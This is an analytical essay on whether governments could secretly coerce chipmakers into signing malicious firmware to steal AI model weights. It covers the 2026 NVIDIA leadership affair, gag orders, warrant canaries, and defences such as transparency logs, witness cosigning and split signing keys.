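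The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A chipmaker that can sign new firmware can similarly change its product after selling it. The government could therefore penalise a vendor for having an ability that an intelligence agency might ask it to use.

The Commerce Department also acted against Anthropic, using export controls on 12 June to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

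Anthropic survived and is still one of the leading AI developers. A chipmaker might find it harder to refuse, because it has to ship a physical product across borders, and the Commerce Department can stop that product at every border.

### NVIDIA's chief executive and two governments

Within a few weeks in late 2026, NVIDIA faced suspicions of Chinese infiltration and open pressure from the American president. On 29 October the New York Times reported that Chinese intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang. The report concerned his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and is a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which the company denies. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations "entirely baseless vilification and smearing",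 according to The New Indian Express's *AI and spies* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November.

AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026) reports that American officials agreed on the underlying facts but disagreed about what they meant. The FBI assessed that the intelligence did not show Alice Huang to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. The CIA thought it did not clearly show that she held sensitive national-security information or passed it to China, but did not rule out new evidence. A classified memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly indicated that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her.

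Officials briefed congressional staff on 24 November. *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) relays newspaper accounts that the officials said they had no evidence the ministry had directed Huang to begin the relationship. They did not dispute that she had gathered information for China, but reportedly did not think she had passed on anything significant. They admitted they still did not fully understand her role, according to a New York Times passage in Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026).

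According to Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026), an interviewer asked the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, on 5 December about her alleged links to the ministry, and he pointed to Chinese laws that require citizens to share information with the state. Such a duty is a reason for suspicion but does not prove what any one person did. Huang told senators in written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had never given her confidential information and that the American government had never warned him about her.

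#### How the board changed its mind

On 17 November NVIDIA's chairman told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the directors voted to reinstate him, which Nolan (2026) describes as a reversal in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Trump had campaigned publicly for Huang's return, and Semafor reported that he had also telephoned a board meeting to argue for it. The White House told Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, that Trump was "totally involved".

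The board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Huang's return posed no national-security risk. It did not name the officials or describe their evidence. The same announcement described Huang as the target of a foreign intelligence effort; Tatlow (2026) analyses the announcement in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*. *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that administration officials had spent the weekend planning and had given the company assurances. A governance expert quoted in *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026) thought Huang's return became inevitable once the directors no longer felt legally vulnerable.

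Of the board's advisers, only the government could offer an official judgment based on secret intelligence. The directors had little means of checking that judgment, and it protected them if they did what the president wanted.

#### What this means for NVIDIA's customers

There is no public report that anyone sought or obtained NVIDIA's signing keys through Huang, or that either government asked him to alter firmware. A chief executive probably cannot sign firmware alone, but can pressure the people who do. An executive who owes his return partly to the president may find it harder to refuse the president's next request.

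Officials can also put pressure on NVIDIA in other ways. *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026) lists investigations by the FBI, the Justice Department and the securities regulator, among others. *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Huang's clearance ended when he resigned and that the government had not restored it by 4 December. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether such companies can be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

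NVIDIA also has leverage. Its shares rose about 30% and lifted the whole market when Huang returned, so a president who cares about share prices has reason not to damage the company. NVIDIA may therefore find it easier than a smaller vendor would to refuse an unreasonable request.

### Whether a dependent company would agree

A government's leverage over a vendor is not evidence that anybody altered firmware. Other companies' responses to requests they could legally refuse are a useful guide to whether a vendor would agree to do so.

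After the attacks of September 2001, several American telephone companies gave the NSA access to calls or call records without a court order. Qwest, a smaller company, reportedly refused because its lawyers doubted that the request was legal. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the NSA had withheld a large contract in revenge, but he was fighting a conviction for insider trading at the time and so had a reason to blame the government.

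| Company and date | What the government wanted | Response | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone companies, 2001 | Calls and records without a court order | Several agreed; Qwest reportedly refused | After about four years |
| RSA, 2004 | A particular random number generator as the default | Agreed, perhaps without knowing of the flaw | After about nine years |
| NVIDIA and AMD, 2025 | A share of revenue from China | Accepted | Within days |
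| Anthropic, 2026 | No restrictions on military use | Refused | During the negotiations |

The two intelligence requests that companies accepted stayed secret for years, and a request for malicious firmware would be more like them than like the revenue deal. But the telephone companies were responding to a national emergency as well as to commercial pressure, and RSA may have thought it was improving its product. Neither case shows that a company would knowingly sabotage its customers to keep a licence.

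#### Lost sales

Foreign customers could punish a vendor severely. CTech's *Intel warns of risks as U.S. government takes 10% stake* reports that, after the 2025 deal, Intel warned investors that the government's stake might harm its international sales. Sales outside the United States had brought in 76% of Intel's revenue the year before. Customers would presumably react far more strongly to false firmware than to a passive shareholding.

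A rough calculation shows when a purely selfish company would refuse. Suppose that refusal would certainly cost it L, and that it would lose F if customers found out that it had agreed. It should refuse if the chance of discovery is greater than:

L ÷ F

The H20 restriction cost NVIDIA about $15 billion in write-offs and lost sales. NVIDIA's market value fell by as much as $300 billion during the day on 9 November 2026, when the board announced an inquiry into Huang. If a firmware scandal did similar damage, the threshold for the risk of discovery would be 15 ÷ 300, or 5%. This calculation compares write-offs and lost sales with market value, so it gives only a sense of scale. A threat to all of NVIDIA's foreign sales would make the threshold much higher, and the company might accept a much greater risk of discovery.

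#### Staff and lawyers

Managers would also need engineers to write and sign the firmware. Yahoo's head of security resigned over a scanner that the law apparently required, and Crypto AG's engineers repeatedly strengthened ciphers that the company's owners wanted weak. Engineers have even more reason to object to an informal government request, because managers cannot say that the law leaves them no choice.

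Helping voluntarily also carries more legal risk than obeying an order. FISA and the Defense Production Act protect companies that comply with them, but a chipmaker that helped without an order might have no such protection. Foreign prosecutors could charge it with hacking either way. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the telephone companies before Congress gave them retroactive immunity in 2008. A careful company lawyer would therefore ask for a written order, and officials would have to find a law that allowed one.

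## Gag orders, warrant canaries and what a vendor can reveal

A written order gives the vendor some legal protection, but it usually comes with a gag order, a legal ban on revealing that the order exists or what it requires. The third premise, that the act can stay secret, depends partly on these bans. A vendor that has helped without an order may be free to talk, unless officials have classified the request or had its managers sign secrecy agreements, but it has its own reasons to keep quiet.

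### Who may know, and for how long

American courts have examined the gag on national security letters most closely. The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records without asking a judge. The U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* limits the demand to details such as names, addresses and billing records, so the FBI could not use a letter to get a signing key. A senior FBI official can ban disclosure by certifying that it may endanger national security or somebody's life, or interfere with an investigation or with diplomacy. The recipient may still tell a lawyer and the staff it needs to comply, but the ban then binds them too.

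A recipient that wants to speak can notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to keep the ban. Under *Judicial review of requests for information* in the U.S. Code, the judge must keep the ban if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the same harms. The ban stays in force while the judge decides.

The government might try to obtain firmware or keys with the other three instruments in the table, and their secrecy rules are at least as strict.

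| Demand | Who may know | How long the ban lasts | Penalty for disclosure | How to challenge the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national security letter | Staff who must help, lawyers and anyone the FBI permits | No fixed limit, but FBI rules require a review three years after the investigation opens and when it closes | Up to five years in prison for someone who meant to obstruct an investigation | Notify the government, which must then go to court |
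| US surveillance order or directive under FISA | In practice, staff who must help and lawyers | No fixed limit | Contempt of court, or up to ten years in prison for revealing classified communications intelligence | Secret surveillance court, then its court of appeal |
| British technical capability notice | Anyone the Home Secretary permits | No fixed limit | No specific criminal penalty, but the government could seek an injunction | Investigatory Powers Tribunal |
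| Australian assistance or capability notice | Staff who must help, lawyers, oversight bodies and anyone the authorities permit | No fixed limit | Up to five years in prison | Ask the authorities for permission, or seek judicial review |

None of these bans has a fixed end date, so a theft of model weights could stay legally secret long after the weights had lost their value. But an engineer under a gag order can still resign, and when someone as senior as Yahoo's head of security leaves, colleagues and reporters may ask why.

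### How exactly a company may count its orders

Until 2014, the US government treated even the number of national-security demands a company had received as classified. It relaxed this rule after Edward Snowden's disclosures, and in 2015 Congress gave companies under a gag four ways to report:

1. Twice a year, with separate totals for letters and FISA orders, in bands of 1,000.
2. Twice a year, with separate but less detailed totals, in bands of 500.
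3. Twice a year, with one combined total, in bands of 250.
4. Once a year, with one combined total, in bands of 100.

Every band starts at zero, so a company that had received one order and a company that had received 90 would both report "0–99" in the annual format.

Twitter wanted to publish more precise figures, and in 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report with its exact totals for the second half of 2013. It also wanted to state "zero" for any kind of order it had not received. The FBI refused, but offered to let Twitter say that the government's requests affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users. Twitter sued. One of its lawyers passed a background check for a security clearance, but the government still would not show him the classified evidence.

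In March 2023, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the government in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023). The court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a limit on speech, and found that the government had passed it. The majority relied mainly on classified statements that it could not describe, and accepted that exact numbers could show foreign adversaries which services the government was watching and which were safer to use. Judge VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the unclassified evidence was enough. EFF, a digital-rights group that had supported Twitter in court, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". In January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

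A chipmaker that has never received a demand is not under a gag order and can report zero. If it later switched to "0–249", customers could infer that it had received a demand. Congress appears to allow this signal but delays it. In the first two formats, the figures for FISA orders must be at least 180 days old, and a company must leave out the first such order for a new product or service for 540 days. The annual format covers a year that ended at least a year before publication. Only the third format can include FISA orders from the previous 180 days. In any format, an order to sign malicious firmware would look the same as an order for one customer's emails.

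### Why a British tribunal confirmed Apple's notice

The British government's policy is to "neither confirm nor deny" secret surveillance measures. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, trace it to the nineteenth century and explain why officials apply it even to false reports. If officials denied only the false reports, their silence about the others would confirm them. The policy is not itself a law, but section 255(8) of the Investigatory Powers Act bars a company from revealing a technical capability notice without the minister's permission.

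The policy worked well against ordinary requests for information. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who hears freedom-of-information disputes, considered a request about the notice Apple had reportedly received. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) found that the Home Office was entitled to refuse to confirm whether it held any information on the subject.

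Apple and the campaign groups then challenged the policy in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The hearing on 17 September had three parts. The first was open to the public. The judges excluded the campaign groups from the second, and both the groups and Apple from the third. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued on behalf of the excluded parties.

By law the tribunal may not disclose anything that would harm national security, and judges normally accept the government's view of what would. But Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that this respect depends on the judges having confidence in how officials reached their view. Here they had several reasons for doubt:

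- The Times and the Financial Times had cited government sources about the notice. The Home Office told the tribunal that its leak investigations had found no source, but gave no details of them. The judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings.
- The government had allowed Apple to brief senior American officials about the case, which the judges considered another clear departure from the policy.
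- The Home Office produced no assessment showing that the tribunal's earlier disclosures, in April 2025, had done any damage.

On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges also said Google's chatbot would tell anyone who asked. Keenan and Basri believe this was the first time a court had confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

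The notice's contents are still secret. The judges agreed that publishing all the material would harm national security, but they will decide later whether some details can be published. They also issued two further judgments that the public cannot read. The tribunal can hear two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public in 2027. These concern whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and whether a minister can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers.

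After the ruling, a government spokesperson openly discussed the notice, saying it "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Martin also notes that the government can still withdraw or settle a case to avoid confirming something.

US Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson had written to the tribunal shortly before the hearing. According to their letter, Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had explicitly barred it from discussing further details with Congress. The minister's power to decide who may be told can therefore extend to a foreign legislature. A chipmaker under a similar notice might be unable to warn politicians who could help it resist.

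The ruling would probably not help a chipmaker's customers discover a notice. The tribunal confirmed what newspapers had reported 21 months earlier, and it relied on the government's own briefings to those newspapers. Apple had also withdrawn a feature, and millions of people could see that it was gone. An order to sign firmware for one server would affect far fewer people, and if nobody leaked it, the judges would have no publicity to rely on.

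### A monthly statement that stops

A warrant canary is a company's regular statement that it has received no secret order. If the company receives one, it stops making the statement, so customers can infer the order without being told. A policy of "neither confirm nor deny" avoids regular denials because stopping them would reveal the secret, and a warrant canary uses that same effect deliberately.

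Suppose a chipmaker posts this on the first day of each month: "We have never signed secret firmware, surrendered a signing key or certified a chip we did not make, and nobody has ordered us to." The statement appears from January to April but not on 1 May. The silence could mean any of the following:

- One of the listed orders arrived in April.
- A different secret demand arrived, and the lawyers thought the statement had become misleading.
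- The lawyers decided that the canary was too risky, although no order had arrived.
- New managers dropped it for commercial reasons.
- An employee forgot to post it.

The value of the warning depends on how often a canary stops for innocent reasons. If *p* is the monthly chance of an order, *e* is the chance of an innocent lapse, and the company always stops after an order, then:

chance that silence means an order = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × e)

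If a company receives a secret order in one month out of 1,000 and always lets its warrant canary lapse when it does, and innocent lapses happen in one month out of 100, the probability that a lapse means an order is about 9%. It rises to about 91% if innocent lapses happen only once in 10,000 months, but few companies are that careful.

A canary's warning can also come too late. A state that obtained a signed patch on 2 April could copy a developer's weights the same day, four weeks before the vendor's statement failed to appear. Canaries are more useful against a weakness that has to stay secret for years.

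#### Apple, Reddit and Riseup

Apple said in its first transparency report, in November 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the NSA had used to collect telephone records in bulk. Its next reports omitted the statement. Apple's lawyers may have removed it because of rules on reporting in bands that the government had introduced since the first report, though many readers assumed that an order had arrived.

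Reddit stated in its transparency report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter or a FISA order. The report for 2015 omitted that statement. When users asked why, chief executive Steve Huffman said he had been advised not to say anything either way. Such a reply makes an order seem likely but does not reveal what any order was for.

The public learned the reason for a lapsed canary in only one well-known case. Riseup, an email provider popular with activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016, and some users feared that the government was monitoring the whole service. In February 2017 Riseup explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants, one about an extortion ring and the other about ransomware. Both were ordinary criminal investigations that most users would have had no reason to fear.

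### Whether a court can compel a false statement

No American court is known to have ruled on whether a company can be forced to keep publishing a warrant canary that has become false. The company would have a strong First Amendment argument against such an order, as would a chipmaker ordered to falsely certify a chip. An order to deceive customers would be much harder to justify than an order to say nothing.

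The government could argue that stopping the canary is itself a disclosure, because using a prearranged signal to reveal an order has the same effect as announcing it. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging service Signal, said every lawyer he had asked expected the legal consequences to be the same too. *Twitter v. Garland* also supports this argument, because the court upheld a ban on publishing truthful numbers, including a truthful zero for one type of order. A judge might therefore punish a company for designing such a signal, without ever ordering it to lie. A cautious company would ask the court for permission before letting the canary lapse, but the court could take longer than a month to answer.

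Warrant canaries are riskier outside the United States. Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment, and section 255(8) of the Investigatory Powers Act bans disclosing a notice's existence without specifying the means of disclosure. Australian law is more explicit. Under a 2015 law on warrants for journalists' telephone and internet records, revealing that a warrant does or does not exist can bring two years in prison. The Assistance and Access Act also restricts disclosing that no notice exists, but it lets a provider publish the total number of notices it received over a period of at least six months. If zero counts as a total, a chipmaker in Australia could lawfully publish a canary covering such a period, with exact numbers that American law would forbid.

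### What chipmakers publish

Apple, Google and Microsoft regularly report how many government requests for user data they receive. As of December 2026, Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Arm are not known to publish regular counts of government demands for firmware, keys or design changes. Arm differs because it mostly licenses processor designs to other companies, which normally control the signing keys for their own chips.

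A standard transparency report would not fill this gap, because it counts accounts and customers. A request for the key that signs firmware for millions of processors may not concern any user account. A chipmaker could give a state the means to read all its users' data and still truthfully report that it had disclosed none.

The internet company Cloudflare offers a better model. Its transparency reports have stated that it has never handed over its own or its customers' encryption keys, and has never weakened its encryption at a government's request. A chipmaker could adapt these statements to cover unpublished firmware and false certificates.

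#### "No backdoors" under a gag order

Chipmakers publish general denials, such as NVIDIA's 2025 statement that its chips have no backdoors. Such a denial can be literally true and still omit what a customer most needs to know.

| Statement | What could still have happened |
|---|---|
| "Our chips have no backdoors" | The vendor gave a state its signing key, or will sign a malicious patch later |
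| "We have never built a backdoor" | The vendor surrendered a key or certified a false chip |
| "We have never surrendered a key, signed secret firmware or certified a false chip" | A spy stole the key, or a state is using an unrepaired flaw |

When Apple withdrew its encryption feature from Britain in February 2025, it could not legally mention any government notice. The Record reported that Apple stressed it had "never built a backdoor or master key". That statement was probably true, because Apple had removed the feature instead of weakening it, but users had to guess why.

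A gag order requires a vendor to stay silent about the order, but does not clearly permit the vendor to keep repeating a denial that has become false. A denial with a date on it is the easiest to leave online, because it may have been true when the vendor published it. NVIDIA's 2025 statement is therefore weak evidence about its firmware in December 2026.

American securities law makes it risky for a listed company to repeat a false denial. Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, forbids deliberate or reckless false statements and half-truths about facts that matter to investors. A secret agreement to sign malicious firmware would surely matter to investors in a company that sells confidential computing. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. A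 vendor is therefore safer if it has never denied having backdoors, which gives its lawyers a reason to oppose precise denials and canaries.

Companies may leave classified information out of their filings with the securities regulator. The Securities Exchange Act also excuses a company from certain rules on accounting records and internal controls if it is helping with national security under a written directive from a federal agency head acting on the president's authority. Neither exception expressly permits false statements to investors. But shareholders who sued would need evidence of the secret work, and the government could try to keep that evidence out of court by claiming it is a state secret.

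## Technical limits on secret coercion and who remains exposed

A gag order can stop a vendor from talking about secret firmware, but the firmware still has to run on a customer's server. If customers refuse all firmware that the vendor has not made public, a secret version is of little use. The main way to enforce this rule is a transparency log, a public list of released software that anyone can check. A government can still force a vendor to sign malicious firmware, but a log can make that firmware very hard to use in secret.

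### How a log exposes a version made for one target

Sigsum, an open design for such logs, assumes that a powerful attacker controls the vendor's signing system. Its designers cite the FBI's 2016 request to Apple as a milder case, in which the vendor signs something harmful and sends it to only a few users. For chip firmware, the process would work like this:

1. The vendor computes a hash of the firmware, signs it and submits it to the log.
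2. The log's operator adds the entry to a list that can grow but never change.
3. Independent organisations, called witnesses, check that nobody has removed or altered earlier entries, and then sign the log's current state.
4. The vendor distributes the firmware with a proof that its hash is in the log.
5. The customer's key server releases its key only if the attested firmware matches a logged hash and enough witnesses have signed.
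6. Monitors, who can be anybody, look for entries that match no announced release.

The proof is short because the log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. With four entries, A to D, the top of the tree is:

top = Hash(Hash(A ‖ B) ‖ Hash(C ‖ D))

To prove that C is in the log, the vendor supplies D and Hash(A ‖ B). The customer combines these with C to compute the top hash and compares it with the value the witnesses signed. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes. The customer need not contact the log, so nobody can defeat the check by blocking the connection.

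Suppose a government orders a chipmaker to sign special firmware for one rented server. The customer's key server will not release the key unless the firmware is in the public log, so the chipmaker has to log it for the attack to work, and that publishes an unexplained hash. Monitors cannot tell from the hash what the firmware does, but they can ask the chipmaker why it exists, and a chipmaker under a gag order will struggle to answer. Sigsum's designers warn that the log offers no protection if nobody watches it.

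The customer also needs a truthful hash of the firmware. AMD's report gives no hash of the microcode, and hostile firmware could report a false hash. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also raises this risk. A firmware log doesn't protect against a surrendered certificate key, because a forger can copy a logged hash into a false attestation. Vendors could reduce that risk by logging chip certificates too, so that a certificate for an invented chip would appear in a public log.

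Unmitigated Risk reports that standard formats for publishing firmware measurements had matured by December 2025 but that few vendors were using them.

### Split views and independent witnesses

A state might also coerce the log's operator. The operator could show the victim a log that includes the malicious firmware and show everyone else a log that omits it, which engineers call a split view.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) described how an attacker could defeat Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. To make the Chrome browser accept a false certificate, an attacker needed only three servers' keys, one from a certificate issuer and two from logs. An attacker who also controlled the victim's internet connection could hide the fraud indefinitely.

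Their remedy, called CoSi, is to have many witnesses sign each statement before any customer will accept it. The researchers had cases like the chipmaker's in mind, since they mention governments that might "coerce or bribe vendors" to send compromised updates to particular users. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting versions of a log. If there are N witnesses and everyone requires W signatures, a split view therefore needs at least this many dishonest witnesses:

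2W − N

With 15 witnesses and a threshold of ten, the answer is five, because any two groups of ten must share at least five members.

More witnesses make coercion harder, but collecting their signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. CoSi combines the signatures into one, which is typically smaller than 100 bytes. In a test with about 8,000 simulated witnesses and realistic network delays, each round of signing took about two seconds. Adding CoSi to a Certificate Transparency server took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work.

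Witnesses can also refuse to sign a second file with the same version number, which would catch a vendor that reused the number of a genuine microcode patch. Witnesses do not judge whether firmware is safe. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* states this limit and describes a working network of 15 small witness devices held by volunteers around the world. One team at Google, TrustFabric, is behind the whole network, so the devices are less independent than they look. Customers worried about coercion by a particular government need witnesses that answer to different governments.

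### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a system of this kind. *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical post Apple published in 2024, explains how iPhones send AI requests to Apple's servers when a task is too demanding for the phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software matches a public log can read it. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it. Outsiders therefore see the hash of new software immediately but may wait three months to inspect the software, and a spy could finish an operation in that time.

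Apple also tries to prevent anyone from singling out a user. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. As a result, a spy who controlled one server could not steer a chosen person's requests to it. A company that uploads its own model's weights does not get this anonymity, because it sends them to the particular machines it rents.

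In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's datacentres, where it uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware involved, which should make it harder to add a fake machine undetected. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on "at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors". Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

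flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that outsiders cannot rebuild the software from its source code to confirm what is running. This is a fair criticism, although researchers can still study the compiled programs that Apple publishes. For protection against governments, a bigger weakness is that Apple alone approves the software, and that Apple and all three suppliers are American. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* covers similar ground for that company's AI service, including software transparency and anonymous routing.

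### What other measures stop

| Measure | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | A program that differs from its published source code | A backdoor in the source code, such as the replaced constant at Juniper |
| Signing split among employees | One bribed employee or one stolen share of the key | An order to the management |
| Signing split among countries | An order from one government | Governments that cooperate, or signers who do not examine what they sign |
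| Customer-supplied randomness | Keys that a spy can guess | Firmware that ignores the customer's number or leaks the key |
| Fixed firmware version | A malicious update after the customer has chosen a version | Flaws and backdoors in the chosen version |
| Attestation from two vendors | A false statement by one vendor | False statements by both, or a malicious chip that handles the data |

A vendor can split its signing key into shares so that a signature requires, for example, any three of five holders. A chipmaker could give shares to independent organisations in Switzerland and Japan and require their participation. An American order to the chipmaker would then not be enough to obtain a signature. Foreign subsidiaries would be poor choices as holders, since a court could order the parent company to instruct them. The outside holders could also delay an urgent repair. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled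 Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) extends the idea to a security processor attached to each AI chip, whose rules a quorum of states could set and update.

Customer-supplied randomness sounds simple. The chip combines its own random number with one from the customer:

key = Hash(chip's number ‖ customer's number)

A spy who can predict the first number still needs the second, so the customer has to deliver it secretly. That is hard in the rented-server example, because the first secure connection depends on the key that the chip is about to make. If the customer sends its number unencrypted, the spy can record it and compute the key. The method works better for a customer that owns the machine and can load the number on site.

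As a related precaution, Flashbots recommends that the chip generate its permanent identity key only after delivery. The manufacturer then has no copy to surrender, although it could still certify a false key.

A customer who locks the firmware version must give up or delay security updates. A reasonable compromise is to accept new firmware only after it has been in a public log for, say, 30 days and outsiders have examined it. During those 30 days the customer remains exposed to any flaw the update repairs, so a firm that mainly fears criminals should probably update sooner.

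### Two vendors under one government

Suppose a customer releases its key only when hardware from two vendors confirms what a server is running. If each vendor has a 5% chance of being subverted, and the two chances are independent, the chance that both are subverted is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

The second vendor cuts the risk from one in 20 to one in 400. When the chances are not independent, the second number has to be the chance of subverting the second vendor given that the first has already fallen. A government with power over both might succeed with the second four times out of five:

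0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4%

If the government always coerces both vendors together, the risk is 5%, and the second vendor adds no protection. Apple's arrangement with Intel, NVIDIA and Google therefore protects users much better against a thief or a rogue employee at one supplier than against the US government.

Adding a second vendor reduces the risk only when both vendors check the same thing, for example when a separate security chip also measures the processor's firmware. In the rented-server example, the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU both handle the weights in readable form, so malicious firmware in either could leak them. If each vendor independently has a 5% chance of being subverted, the chance that at least one is subverted is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly twice the risk from one vendor alone.

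### Flaws in the silicon

None of these measures protects the circuits. Every customer could run the same logged and reproducible firmware on a processor whose random number generator had been sabotaged at the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) examines defences from chip design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) draws on that work and lists three of the attacks: malicious circuitry in a design block bought from another company, altered dopants, and a whole piece of silicon swapped inside the chip's package. A vendor cannot repair any of them with an update.

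Inspectors could compare a sample of chips with a blueprint only if the manufacturer published one. The most advanced process with open files that Flashbots found was 130 nanometres, while the most advanced chips use processes of around 2 nanometres. Baker and colleagues suggest removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so they propose working on many copies at once, which would be expensive.

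A log doesn't reveal honest mistakes either, so a state could still exploit an unfixed flaw that it learned of through a disclosure rule like China's.

A good log would make it hard for a state to hide firmware built for a single target for long. Most server chips do not yet have such a log, so for now the third premise depends mainly on how many people know the secret and whether they talk.

### Why a state would usually choose another route

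The fourth premise is that a state would rather go through the chipmaker than take an easier route. There are no public figures for most of the costs, so these comparisons are rough judgements.

| Route | Cost | Speed | Secrecy | Damage if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce the chipmaker | High, and the state still needs access to the server or its traffic | Weeks or months, unless the state already holds a key | Depends on the vendor's engineers and lawyers | Very high: foreign customers might abandon the country's chips |
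| Order the cloud operator to act | Low where the state has jurisdiction | Days or weeks | Good under a gag order | High for the country's cloud companies |
| Hack the customer | Moderate | Days to months | Good until somebody detects it | Usually limited, since the state can deny it |
| Exploit a known flaw | Often low | Days, once the state has access | Good, because it resembles ordinary crime | Limited, though the vendor may repair the flaw |

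If the customer has set everything up properly, an order to the cloud operator produces only encrypted weights. But the state could combine the order with a physical attack like *TEE.fail*, which needs no help from the chipmaker.

A state has many existing flaws to exploit. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2026 attack, TDXRay, that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from an encrypted virtual machine by monitoring how the software used the processor's cache. It also cites a survey in which 84% of IT leaders called checking attestations their biggest difficulty with the technology. If a customer doesn't check attestations properly, a state doesn't need to forge one.

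So the fourth premise usually fails for a single theft. Coercing a chipmaker makes more sense against a careful customer in a guarded building abroad, especially if the state expects to use the same key or method against many such targets. Coercion will also become more attractive if engineers fix the flaws that are cheaper to exploit and customers get better at checking attestations.

### Four users

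#### A firm guarding against criminals or cloud staff

A hospital that wants to protect patients' records from thieves and curious administrators has little reason to worry about coerced vendors, because criminals cannot issue legal orders and cloud technicians cannot sign firmware. The hospital should check attestations properly, install security fixes quickly and keep its revocation lists current. It should also find out who has physical access to the server, because a dishonest technician could attach a device to the memory.

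#### An American AI company and its own government

American officials can serve a subpoena or warrant on an American developer directly. Trusted hardware does not help, because the company holds the decryption key and can be punished for refusing a valid order. The government would need the chipmaker's help only if it wanted the weights without the company's knowledge. The law makes that difficult, since Section 702 excluded American targets and the other routes require probable cause. The company is therefore not very exposed to coercion of its chipmaker, though it remains highly exposed to direct orders from its government. The hardware is more useful to it against foreign governments.

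#### A foreign firm and Washington

A European developer that rents NVIDIA GPUs from an American cloud company is the most exposed of the three commercial users. American surveillance law gives foreigners abroad much less protection than it gives Americans. The US government may also have power over the chipmaker, the cloud operator and the attestation service, so adding a second American vendor hardly helps.

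The developer can reduce its exposure further by changing the operator. If it rents hardware in a well-guarded building from a company in its own country, the American government might obtain signed firmware but would still need a hacker or an agent to load it. Logs with witnesses in several countries would make this harder. Buying Chinese chips would mainly replace exposure to the American government with exposure to the Chinese government. For most foreign firms, an ordinary hack is still the more likely threat.

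#### Rival states that want to verify an AI agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, each would want proof that the other was complying. Chips that attest to their own workloads could in principle provide that proof. But China would have to trust American chipmakers, and the United States would have to trust either Chinese chips or American chips that had spent years in Chinese hands. The easier routes are less useful here because neither state can give orders to the other's datacentre operators, and the stakes would justify almost any expense. All four premises are therefore most likely to hold in this case.

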